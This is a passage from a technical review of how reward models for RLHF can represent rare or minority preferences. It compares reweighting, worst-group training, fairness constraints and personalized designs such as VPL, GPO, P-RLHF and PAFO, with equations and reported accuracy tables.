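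Oversampling repeats some pairs instead. If every pair from group $g$ appears $k_g$ times, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{over}}=-\frac{1}{\sum_i k_{g(i)}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_{g(i)}\,\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen},i}-r_{\text{rejected},i}),$$

which has the same minimum as reweighting with $w_g=k_g$. Undersampling reaches a similar balance by discarding pairs from the majority.

Worst-group training, a form of distributionally robust optimization, does not fix the weights in advance. It minimises the average loss $\mathcal L_g$ of whichever group is worst off:

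$$\min_r\max_g \mathcal L_g(r)=\min_r\max_{\alpha}\sum_g \alpha_g\,\mathcal L_g(r),$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The algorithm raises a group's weight while its loss is high, so the size of the group has no direct effect on how much it counts. (The MaxMin objective of Chakraborty and colleagues applies the same principle when training the language model.)

### What extra weight does in a pooled model

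In the earlier 80/20 example, where people follow their own group's view 90% of the time, giving minority labels a weight $w$ changes the fitted probability for the majority's choice on a conflict pair to

$$q(w)=\frac{0.8\times0.9+0.2w\times0.1}{0.8+0.2w}.$$

| Weight on minority labels | Probability for majority's choice | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
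| 1 | 0.74 | 58% | 90% | 84% |
| 1.3 | 0.70 | 58% | 90% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 58% | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 90% | 58% | 64% |

Below a weight of 4, the probabilities change but the rankings don't. At exactly 4 the two responses tie, and above 4 the minority's preferred response ranks higher in every conflict pair. The threshold rises as the group gets smaller, to 9 for a 10% group and 19 for a 5% group. It also rises when the group labels less consistently. If the 20% group followed its own view only 70% of the time, its labels would need more than eight times the weight.

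Worst-group training would settle on the tie, where both groups have the same loss. That raises accuracy for the worse-off group from 58% to 74% and lowers it for the majority by 16 points. A language model trained on these scores would get no guidance on questions where the two groups disagree.

Worst-group training also has trouble with careless annotators. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.67 on the labels of people who follow their own view 60% of the time, compared with 0.33 for people who follow it 90% of the time. The method would therefore keep adding weight to the careless group even once the model predicted its labels as well as possible.

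Extra weight is more useful where the groups don't conflict. If only the minority asks about beekeeping, counting its labels more heavily speeds up learning about beekeeping without overruling anyone. Extra weight can also help when the model's input includes who is asking.

### Small weights in a personalized model

Zhao and colleagues tested this second case on their two simulated populations. They began with a personalized reward model that adds a learned representation of each user to the input, then tried two corrections. One was reweighting, with a weight of 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3 on minority pairs. The other was regularization, which adds a penalty for differences between users' reward distributions:

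$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{fair}}.$$

| Training | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized model, no correction | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| Reweighting | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| Regularization | 71.33% | 90.06% | 69.13% | 78.98% |

On Personal-LLM, reweighting raised minority accuracy by 3 percentage points without lowering majority accuracy. But the gain is only nine of the minority's 300 test pairs. Zhao and colleagues also reported the setting with the highest majority accuracy among those that improved fairness, a selection rule that favoured this outcome.

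The DSP figures are based on more data. With reweighting, the model judged about 46 more of the 1,500 minority pairs correctly and about 172 more of the 8,500 majority pairs incorrectly. Overall accuracy therefore fell from 77.09% to 75.83%, but the gap between the groups shrank from 8.7 points to 3.7.

Weights this small would do almost nothing in an ideal pooled model. A weight of 1.3 raises the effective share of each rare style in DSP from 5% to about 6%, still far below the shares of the two popular styles, so no ranking between a rare and a popular style would change. The gains therefore suggest that the personalized model could represent the rare tastes but had underfitted them, as expected from gradient dominance. The majority's loss on DSP is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues trained for only one pass on it, which may have been too little for the model to fit both groups. Training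 for longer with the same weights would test this.

Regularization did little to improve accuracy for either minority. One likely reason is that it evens out rewards, which doesn't necessarily even out accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which distils separate group models into one, had higher minority accuracy than both corrections.

### Letting the algorithm choose the weights

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply worst-group training to preference data. The method trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and adds the group's name or number to the prompt. At each step, the algorithm draws a pair at random, raises the weight of that pair's group according to the loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model in proportion to the group's new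 weight. It also multiplies the loss by $N/N_g$, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the group, because pairs from small groups come up less often.

They first simulated two groups with 300 labelled pairs in total. When the groups differed only in size, ordinary importance weighting came fairly close to the new method. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, importance weighting had no effect, because its weights depend only on group size and were all 1. Worst-group training still reduced the worse-off group's loss in that case.

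The second experiment trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Worst-group training raised the lowest accuracy among the countries and narrowed the differences in loss. The two countries that needed extra weight were the second and fifth in the study's numbering. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 data points, while China, the smallest group with 309, did not need extra weight.

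This experiment provides little evidence about rare preferences because Ramesh and colleagues treated each country's most popular answer to a question as the preferred response, which excluded less popular answers within that country. They also acknowledge that optimising for the worst-off group can lower average performance, and offer a version that balances average performance against that of the worst-off group.

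Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put a limit on the differences between groups instead. Their loss is

$$\min_r\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}(r)+\sum_k\lambda_k C_k(r),$$

where each $C_k$ measures how far a pair of groups exceeds the permitted difference, and the penalty $\lambda_k$ grows for as long as it does. In the simplest version, the average probability that the model gives to people's chosen responses must be about the same in every group. A pooled model can't escape the trade-off this way. In the 80/20 example, perfect equality again requires a probability of 0.5 on conflict pairs, the same as a weight of four.

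Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and evaluated them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. With the simplest constraint, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and accuracy on those questions fell by less than a point or rose. The baselines were the original language models rather than reward models trained on PRISM without the constraint, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. Avoiding stereotypes is also a different goal from predicting what a minority prefers. Choi and colleagues also report that differences between PRISM's groups shrank, but as with FaRM, this need not mean that anyone was better served.

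### Training on what a global model gets wrong

When nobody has recorded which preferences are rare, a developer could look for labels that contradict an existing reward model. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, do this to build a separate model for each of seven countries in PRISM, including Chile, Israel and Canada. They start from a "global" reward model trained on general preference data and calculate $p$, the probability that it gives to the response a participant chose. They keep a pair only if $p$ is below a threshold, then weight its loss by

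$$W=\min\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p},\,1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight falls. With $\beta=1$, a choice that the global model considered 40% likely has a weight of 0.67, and one that it considered 10% likely has a weight of 0.11. The method therefore concentrates on disagreements but gives the largest ones the least influence, because Oh and colleagues suspect that many of those are mistakes or extreme views.

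They also tested the opposite rule, which gives large disagreements more weight. The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries for models based on OpenAssistant's reward model. The last column gives approximate values calculated from the other figures.

| Training on a country's pairs | All test pairs | Pairs the global model got wrong | Pairs it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
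| All pairs, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| All pairs, more weight on large disagreements | 56.6% | 46.7% | 64% |
| All pairs, less weight on large disagreements | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Only disagreements, equal weights | 46.9% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Only disagreements, less weight on large ones | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
| The same, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |

Giving large disagreements extra weight, rather than weighting all pairs equally, raised accuracy by 19 points on the pairs the global model had got wrong and lowered it by about 23 points on the pairs it had got right. Training only on disagreements gave worse overall accuracy than guessing. A model trained only on the global model's mistakes can do well on them by reversing the global model's rankings, including the correct ones.

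The best version beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points, and its tuned threshold of 0.7 included pairs that the global model had predicted correctly but with low confidence. With Tülu 3, a larger reward model, the best version reached 63.0% and ordinary fine-tuning 62.9%. Oh and colleagues reserved 15% of each country's participants for testing, so a country with 40 participants would have only six in the test set. With so few people, a difference of about one point is weak evidence.

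Disagreement with the global model also doesn't reliably indicate a rare preference. That model was wrong on 41% of pairs, and its errors must include many common preferences it failed to learn, as well as careless labels. To give rare preferences more weight, a developer would first have to distinguish them from these common preferences and careless labels, which takes several labels from the same person.

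### Why weights can stop working

Weights can also lose their effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the two were no longer clearly related. Networks trained with different weights agreed with each other about as often as networks trained with the same weights from different random starting points.

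The cause is the shape of the loss. Once a model ranks a pair correctly by a large reward difference $m$, the Bradley-Terry loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight of $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the reward difference by 5.5. This reduction matters a lot when differences are around 1 but hardly at all when they reach 100, and training keeps increasing them if the model can fit every label. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explain how the effect of weighting fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Oversampling has the same weakness, since including an example four times is equivalent to giving it a weight of four.

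Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, reply that a different loss solves the problem. Theirs falls as $1/m^{a}$ for large $m$, for some positive $a$. Since

$$\frac{w}{m^{a}}=\frac{1}{(m/w^{1/a})^{a}},$$

a weight now divides the reward difference instead of subtracting from it, so it matters however large the difference becomes. In networks that fitted all their training images, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the usual loss with the same kind of weighting. It worked better still with exaggerated weights. In one setting that they analyse, a 10 to 1 imbalance calls for a weight of about 1,000.

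Byrd and Lipton found that a simpler remedy, penalizing large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence, and Wang and colleagues found that another, stopping training early, helped under both losses. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists importance tempering as another way to adjust the model's decision boundary.

How much this fading matters for a reward model depends on whether the model can fit all its labels. If several people judged the same pair and disagreed, a pooled model can't fit all their labels, so the weights keep their effect permanently, as in the 80/20 example. If each pair has only one label, a large model may memorise even the dissenting labels, and the effect of the weights can then fade. It still faded when Byrd and Lipton reversed 5% of their labels. A personalized model could in principle fit everyone's labels, so the effect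 could fade there too. The weights used by Zhao and colleagues had an effect partly because training lasted only one or two passes through the data. When Byrd and Lipton trained a language model to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to fade.

Worst-group training can have the same problem. When a model fits every training pair, the training loss is near zero for all groups, so the algorithm can no longer use it to identify the groups whose preferences the model will predict poorly on new prompts.

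### More labels instead of heavier ones

Collecting more labels from under-represented people avoids some of these problems. In the DSP simulation, users with literary tastes supplied 500 pairs. Giving each pair a weight of four makes their total weight equal to that of 2,000 pairs, but it also counts each accidental click four times and adds no new kinds of prompt. Collecting 1,500 more pairs gives the same total weight and also roughly halves the estimation error.

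Heavy weights also make estimates from the whole dataset noisier. A standard formula from survey research gives the effective number of labels as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. If 200 of 1,000 labels have a weight of four and the rest have a weight of one, the effective number is 640.

New examples may keep their effect when weights lose theirs. Byrd and Lipton found that removing some images of one animal clearly changed their networks' predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. The guarantee that Choi and colleagues prove for their method points the same way. Their bound on the difference between groups includes a term proportional to

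$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n_{\min}}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples from the smallest group and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. Leaving out the unknown constant, this is 0.24 for a group with 52 examples at 95% confidence, and getting it down to 0.025 takes about 4,800. More computing time shrinks the other terms in the bound, but only more data from the smallest group shrinks this one.

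The drawback is that people with the rare preference are hard to find. Collecting 1,500 new pairs, at 20 per person, would take 75 more people with literary tastes. If 5% of the population has such tastes, a recruiter would have to screen about 1,500 people, though a few well-chosen comparisons might be enough to screen each person. In a pooled model, the same threshold applies to new labels as to weights.

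### How much should a rare preference count?

Whether a group's accuracy should be 58%, 74% or 90% is a value judgment, because raising it lowers accuracy for other people. Weighting every label equally gives the highest overall accuracy, while worst-group training gives both groups the same accuracy, however small the minority. If the minority were 1% of the population, worst-group training would give each of its labels as much weight as 99 majority labels.

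In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right weight depends on why developers consult annotators, and distinguishes three possible reasons. The first is to extend the designers' own judgment to more cases than they have time to label. In that role, a label the designers would not have chosen is an error, and there is no reason to give it extra weight. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers took roughly this view. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when recruiting annotators they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff.

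Annotators may instead provide evidence. If the evidence concerns what a community thinks, each view should count in proportion to how many people hold it. Suppose 5% of users have literary tastes but only 2% of annotators do. A weight of about 2.6 on those annotators' labels would correct the shortfall, and a higher weight would overrepresent their tastes. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether an answer could hurt somebody, the weight should depend on who is in a position to know. Coyne notes that people outside a group often fail to anticipate how a decision will harm it, so a few informed dissenters may deserve more weight than a large majority. They would deserve it because of what they know, so an opinion about a medicine's correct dose should not get extra weight just because it is rare.

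The third possibility is that annotators have authority as a representative sample of the people the system affects. Majority rule is the usual starting point here, and Coyne observes that people have more reason to accept it when they can expect to win on other issues. Someone with a very low support rate seldom wins, which is the best argument for giving rare preferences more than their proportional share. Coyne places the worst-group method of Ramesh and colleagues in this category because they defend it as equitable treatment of groups. A member of the majority could reply that letting one person's label outweigh 99 others doesn't treat people equally either.

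Coyne recommends separating the questions that annotators answer and choosing the annotators' role in each. Designers would mostly decide tone and style, offensiveness would depend on community standards, and political controversies would call for representative authority. On this view, a developer does no wrong by ignoring the few users who want career advice in verse. Zhao and colleagues consider this unfair, but they accept a remedy only if it leaves the majority no worse off. Developers can meet that condition for style by giving each user a different answer. They can't meet it for a rule that applies to everyone, such as whether a chatbot should state who won a disputed election, so they have to decide how many majority labels one minority label is worth.

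## Do reward models that take account of the person close the gap?

A reward model that receives information about the person or group can correctly predict the choices of two people who want opposite things, which a pooled model cannot do even with more scale or reweighting. It still has to learn each taste from labels, and designs differ mainly in how much they share between people. Separate models for each person or group share nothing, so each needs many labels. A model that shares most of its parameters needs fewer labels per person, but common tastes then shape the parameters that everyone depends on.

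### Finding groups and training a model for each

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, trains one reward model per group without requiring anyone to record the groups beforehand. The developer chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that gives that person's choices the highest combined probability.
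2. Retrain each reward model on the labels of the people in its group.

In a simulation with 60 training users, split evenly between two opposed groups, the algorithm had sorted everyone correctly after the fourth round.

Once accurate group models exist, sorting people into groups is easy. In the 80/20 example, one conflict pair identifies a person's group with 90% accuracy, and three do so with 97% accuracy. Since 40% of pairs are conflict pairs, about eight labels per person are enough. Getting a model to form for a rare taste is harder. With two reward models and the five tastes of the DSP simulation, literary users would have to share a model with people who want something else. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the sorting only on groups of equal size.

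The next stage trains a single language model $\pi$ for everyone by maximising the result for the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\Big\{\mathbb E\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Here $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term penalises drift from the original language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At each step, the algorithm updates the language model in favour of the group with the lowest average reward.

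This comparison between groups can go wrong, because adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change the predictions for that group but might stop the algorithm from treating it as the worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues point out this problem and avoid it in their theory by restricting the form of the reward.

### Sharing features between groups

Separate models suffer from estimation error when a group is small, which is why MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% to approach parity on film reviews. The alternative that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a set of features from everybody's labels and gives each group its own mixture of them:

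$$\theta_u=Bw_u.$$

The vector $\theta_u$ contains group $u$'s reward weights. Each of the $K$ columns of the matrix $B$ describes one shared feature, such as brevity, and $w_u$ lists how much the group cares about each feature. The entries of $w_u$ are non-negative and add up to 1.

Their error bound has the same form as the bound for separate models, but with the size of the whole dataset in place of the number of labels from the group. For a group that supplies 5% of the labels, this would make the main term about 4.5 times smaller.

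However, the bound requires further conditions. If a group supplied no labels, nothing would determine its mixture $w_u$. The saving also depends on the groups having features in common. If only literary users care about rhyme, the model can learn a feature for rhyme only from their 500 pairs, not from the other 9,500 in DSP. A group whose taste depends on features no other group cares about therefore does no better than it would with a separate model.

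The same thing can happen whenever there are at least as many features as groups, because each group can then have its own column of $B$. Both published experiments below have two groups, with $K=2$ for film reviews and $K=16$ for school mathematics. The formula doesn't force the groups to share anything in either experiment, so any benefit must come from how joint training affects the model in practice.

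The table shows how well the generated text matched the minority's true preferences. Text from a model trained directly on those preferences scored 0.81 for film reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

| Minority's share | Films, separate models | Films, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
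| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped at every minority size in the film experiment, where the minority put 30% of its weight on brevity, which the majority wanted. In the mathematics experiment, the groups had only a 20% weight on correctness in common. Sharing features helped there when the minority was small, but did slightly worse than separate models when the minority was 15% or 20%. The minority's score with shared features rose as the minority shrank, whereas estimation error should have made it fall. Perhaps the minority's labels had little influence on the result.

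### Giving one model information about each person

Other designs personalize at the level of the individual. P-RLHF, which *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* introduces, gives each user $i$ an embedding, a short list of learned numbers that goes into the model ahead of the text:

$$e_i=e_0+o_i.$$

All users share $e_0$, while the offset $o_i$ comes from user $i$'s own labels. Dong and colleagues describe a training loss that combines predictions from the user's own embedding with predictions from $e_0$ alone, and the second part amounts to pooled training. A new user has no labels yet, so they get $e_0$. This works well if their preferences are common, but a new user who wants career advice in verse gets roughly what a pooled model would offer, unless a written description of the user makes up for the missing labels.

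*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers the numbers from a person's choices instead of storing them under an identifier. In this method, known as VPL, an encoder network reads the user's labelled pairs $D_u$ and produces a probability distribution $q$ over a list of numbers $z$. The reward model then scores responses with the help of $z$. Training maximises

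$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\ln P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected}\mid z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The left-hand term favors accurate predictions. The other term penalizes any departure of $q$ from a standard normal distribution that is the same for all users, so the encoder learns to describe a person only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, the scale of the rewards can also vary widely from user to user, and VPL adds a step to limit that scale.

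The penalty in the objective may partly explain the collapse that Kim and Kim found, in which the reward model ignores $z$. Rare tastes should be especially easy to ignore. In the two-group example, distinguishing the groups lowers the average loss on conflict pairs by 0.25 when the split is 80/20, by 0.08 when it is 95/5, and by 0.02 when it is 99/1. The benefit to each minority user stays large, but there are fewer such users in the average.

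Kim and Kim's remedy invents an opposite for every user by swapping all of that user's choices. If $\mu$ is the average the encoder produces for the real user and $\mu_{\text{swap}}$ the average for the opposite, an extra loss pushes the two in opposite directions:

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big).$$

A similar term keeps the encoder's uncertainty the same for a set of preferences and its opposite. An encoder that gives the same output for everyone can't satisfy the extra loss. Kim and Kim report less collapse and better predictions. Still, the opposite of a common taste may not be a taste that anybody has, and someone who dislikes numbered lists doesn't necessarily want rhymes.

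*Group Preference Optimization* (2023), or GPO, trains a small network to learn a group's preferences from a few examples. Each training round picks a group at random, splits its labelled data into context and target examples, and trains the network to predict the targets from the context. Afterwards, a new group or person supplies a few labels as context, and the network adapts without any change to its parameters. A small group comes up in training as often as a large one if developers apply GPO to named groups, but if they apply it to individual users, as the comparisons below do, most training rounds involve someone with a common taste.

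Low-rank methods build each person's reward from a small number of base rewards:

$$r_u(x,y)=w_{u,1}\,r_1(x,y)+\dots+w_{u,K}\,r_K(x,y).$$

Everyone's labels help determine the base rewards, so a newcomer's labels only have to determine $K$ weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, needed 10 responses from a user to determine these weights. People in their evaluation preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. Zhao and colleagues list LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues, among the other low-rank designs.

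A small $K$ can represent more than $K$ tastes. Two base rewards are enough for all five in DSP. If the styles are equally spaced around a circle and the base rewards are the horizontal and vertical coordinates, a user whose weights point towards a style will rank that style first. But somebody's labels have to distinguish the styles for the model to place them apart. If nobody in the training population cared about rhyme, a poem and a prose answer might get the same base rewards, and no choice of weights could then separate them.

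### Predicting disagreement without identifying who disagrees

Zhang and colleagues take a different approach, in which the reward model receives no information about the person but predicts how widely opinions of a response vary. One version gives each response an average reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two responses then follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A-\mu_B$ and variance

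$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B,$$

where $\rho$ allows for people judging similar responses similarly. A difference above 1.5 stands for a strong preference for A, one below −1.5 for a strong preference for B, and one between −0.5 and 0.5 for a tie. Training matches the resulting probabilities to the annotators' labels.

Suppose the mean difference is 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 2% of people strongly prefer A and almost nobody strongly prefers B. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 31% strongly prefer A and 16% strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give the same scores in both cases.

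A second version, for datasets such as HelpSteer2 where annotators score each response from 1 to 5, predicts the probability of each score and treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. The best version for each dataset raised AUROC, which measures how well a model picks out sharply divided pairs, by about 0.16 over comparable Bradley-Terry models. Accuracy in predicting individual choices hardly changed; on MultiPref, it was 66.4% for the version with a mean and standard deviation and 66.3% for the best ordinary model.

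These models still rank responses by one average for everyone, so their accuracy was unlikely to improve. In the 80/20 example, a perfect model of this kind would show that opinion is split on the conflict pairs but would still be right about the minority only 58% of the time. A developer could use that information to leave such pairs out of training, or to have the chatbot ask users what they want.

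### One minority user under six designs

Dong and colleagues compared several of these designs using reward models built on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model. Their version of Personal-LLM has eight simulated users, each of which copies the preferences of an existing reward model. The eighth is the only minority user, because a majority vote matches its choices only 33% of the time. The last column is an average calculated from their results for the other seven users.

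| Design | Minority user | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 35% | 77% |
| Pooled model with the user's identifier in the prompt | 36% | 79% |
| VPL | 35% | 77% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |
| User embeddings (P-RLHF) | 57% | 88% |
| Separate model for each user | 71% | 82% |

The pooled model did about as badly as the majority vote. A separate model worked for the minority user, and embeddings partly worked. Compared with separate models, embeddings scored 6 points higher for the other seven users but 14 points lower for the minority user, because that user shared parameters with people who mostly wanted something else.

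VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's to two decimal places for all eight users, which is what a collapsed model would produce. GPO had the best result for the minority user, but it scored below 50% for two of the other users, so its success may be partly luck. The table includes only one minority user, so it can't show how any design handles rare preferences in general.

Sharing can also slow learning when people disagree about nearly everything. In P-SOUPS, a simulated dataset in which users have opposing preferences for expertise, detail and style, separate models reached 74% accuracy with 1,000 training samples, while embeddings reached 55%. With 10,000 samples, embeddings did better, reaching 83% compared with 79% for separate models.

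The only real people in this comparison were five annotators who had judged summaries of Reddit posts. With 35,000 samples, the model with embeddings reached 68% accuracy, compared with 64% for the pooled model and 62% for separate models. The majority vote matched each annotator's choices at least 81% of the time, so none of the five was a minority user.

### Newcomers, and the cost to safety

Dong and colleagues also tested how well the designs adapt to a new user in Personal-LLM.

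| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, no adaptation | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model with further training on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

With only 100 pairs, GPO matched the 85% accuracy of a separate model trained on the new user's full data. This is encouraging for new users with few labels, but it gives little evidence about those with rare preferences. The pooled model was already right 74% of the time, so the new users' preferences were mostly common ones, and Dong and colleagues do not report separate results for new users with unusual preferences.

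They also warn of a "personalization tax". They started from a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on users' preferences, and report falls of up to 20% on tests of those abilities. The loss was largest on P-SOUPS, but their detailed results suggest that personalization itself is not the cause:

| Model after training on P-SOUPS | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
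| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% |
| Separate model for each user | 82% | 77% |
| Pooled model | 70% | 58% |

The pooled model lost more than twice as much as the separate models. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of contradictory labels seems to cause the loss, and separate models avoid some of it because each user's labels are consistent. On the Reddit summaries, where the annotators mostly agreed, separate models lost nothing on either test.

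### Larger simulated minorities

Zhao and colleagues tested three personalized designs on larger minorities, 15 of 100 users in Personal-LLM and 75 of 500 in DSP. PAFO, in the fifth row, is their own method. The specialist, in the last row, is a model they trained further on minority pairs alone.

| Design | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
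| Plain Bradley-Terry | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| VPL | 50.33% | 86.71% | 30.91% | 77.18% |
| GPO | 34.00% | 88.82% | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| User embeddings (P-RLHF) | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |
| Minority specialist | 86.67% | 74.47% | 82.73% | 49.41% |

VPL and GPO did not close the gap in either population, and on Personal-LLM both were less accurate for the minority than the plain model. VPL got 19 fewer of the 300 test pairs right, which could be chance, but GPO got 68 fewer right, which is far too many to be chance. GPO was also slightly more accurate than the plain model for the majority, so it resembles a pooled model that has learned the common preferences better and therefore fails the minority more often.

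GPO's 34% is far below the 81% that Dong and colleagues found for their minority user, and the amount of data may explain some of the difference. Zhao and colleagues had 20 training pairs per user, or 2,000 in all, and GPO has to learn from these both what people like and how to infer it from examples. Dong and colleagues trained on many more pairs from only eight users.

User embeddings narrowed the gap between majority and minority users by far the most, from 31 points to 19 on Personal-LLM and from 47 to 9 on DSP. This is possibly because an embedding is tied directly to a user's identifier, so the model doesn't first have to learn how to infer a person's taste from a list of choices. The larger improvement on DSP fits the prediction from long-tail theory that the number of people with a taste matters. Each rare taste in DSP has 25 users, while the 15 minority users in Personal-LLM probably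 share two or three tastes. But the populations differ in too many other ways for this to be a proper test.

### Training specialists and merging them

PAFO, short for Pareto fairness optimization, aims to help the minority without making the majority worse off. It works in three stages:

1. Train a model with user embeddings, plus examples of responses each user liked, on everybody's labels. This model serves as the majority's specialist.
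2. Train copies of it further on minority pairs to produce minority specialists.
3. Train a single "student" model, which starts as a copy of a minority specialist, to reproduce the predictions of whichever specialist matches the user's group.

The loss in the last stage is

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}$ is the standard Bradley-Terry loss on the user's actual choices. $\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the specialist's. Developers need to know each user's group during training, but the finished model takes only the user's embedding and past choices as input.

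Zhao and colleagues illustrate the result with the literary user who wants job-hunting advice. The first-stage model gave the rhyming answer a reward 3.77 lower than the researcher's list, which implies a 2% chance that this user would prefer the rhymes. PAFO gave the rhyming answer a reward 0.66 higher than the list, which implies a 66% chance.

Over the whole Personal-LLM minority, PAFO judges 14 more of the 300 pairs correctly than user embeddings do. That is a difference of 4.7 percentage points, with a standard error of almost 4 points if the two test results were independent. The evidence from DSP is stronger, because a similar difference there, 72 of 1,500 pairs, is about three times its standard error. Majority accuracy didn't fall in either population, whereas simple reweighting lowered it by 2 points on DSP.

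The merging step contributes to this result. When Zhao and colleagues used the majority's specialist as the only teacher, minority accuracy rose by 1 point on Personal-LLM and stayed level on DSP. When they replaced the specialists' predictions with further ordinary fine-tuning, minority accuracy reached 73.67% on Personal-LLM, only four pairs behind PAFO, but fell to 67.40% on DSP.

PAFO closed only about 29% of the accuracy gap between user embeddings and the minority specialist on Personal-LLM, and about 37% on DSP. The specialist reached 86.67% on Personal-LLM and 82.73% on DSP. The general model was trained on all the minority labels the specialist was, so a shortage of labels can't fully explain its lower accuracy. Gradient dominance is plausibly part of the reason.

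But the specialist also has an easier task, because on DSP it only has to predict the choices of users with rare tastes, who never choose academic or business answers. A model that only learned to rank those two styles last would be right on every pair that includes one of them and on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 75%. The specialist scores only 8 points higher. Much of its success therefore comes from the information that a user belongs to the minority, which a general model has to infer.

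A developer who knows each user's group could skip the merging and send each user's pairs to the right specialist. Zhao and colleagues object that group membership is usually unknown when a model is in use. That is true for new users, but they tested on the same users whose groups they used in training. For those users, separate specialists would have been about 12 points more accurate than PAFO for the minority on Personal-LLM, and about 8 points more accurate on DSP.

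### Real users in small and large clusters

The best results on real people come from *P-GenRM*, which uses a language model that writes out its reasoning. Given a prompt and three of the user's earlier choices, the model describes what the user seems to want in this situation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. It learned to do this from worked examples, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct rankings, and finally from harder pairs.

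It can also repeat the process and average the marks, using the person's own choices in some repetitions and those of similar users in others. The table shows accuracy on challenging subsets of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Every model is built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
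| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
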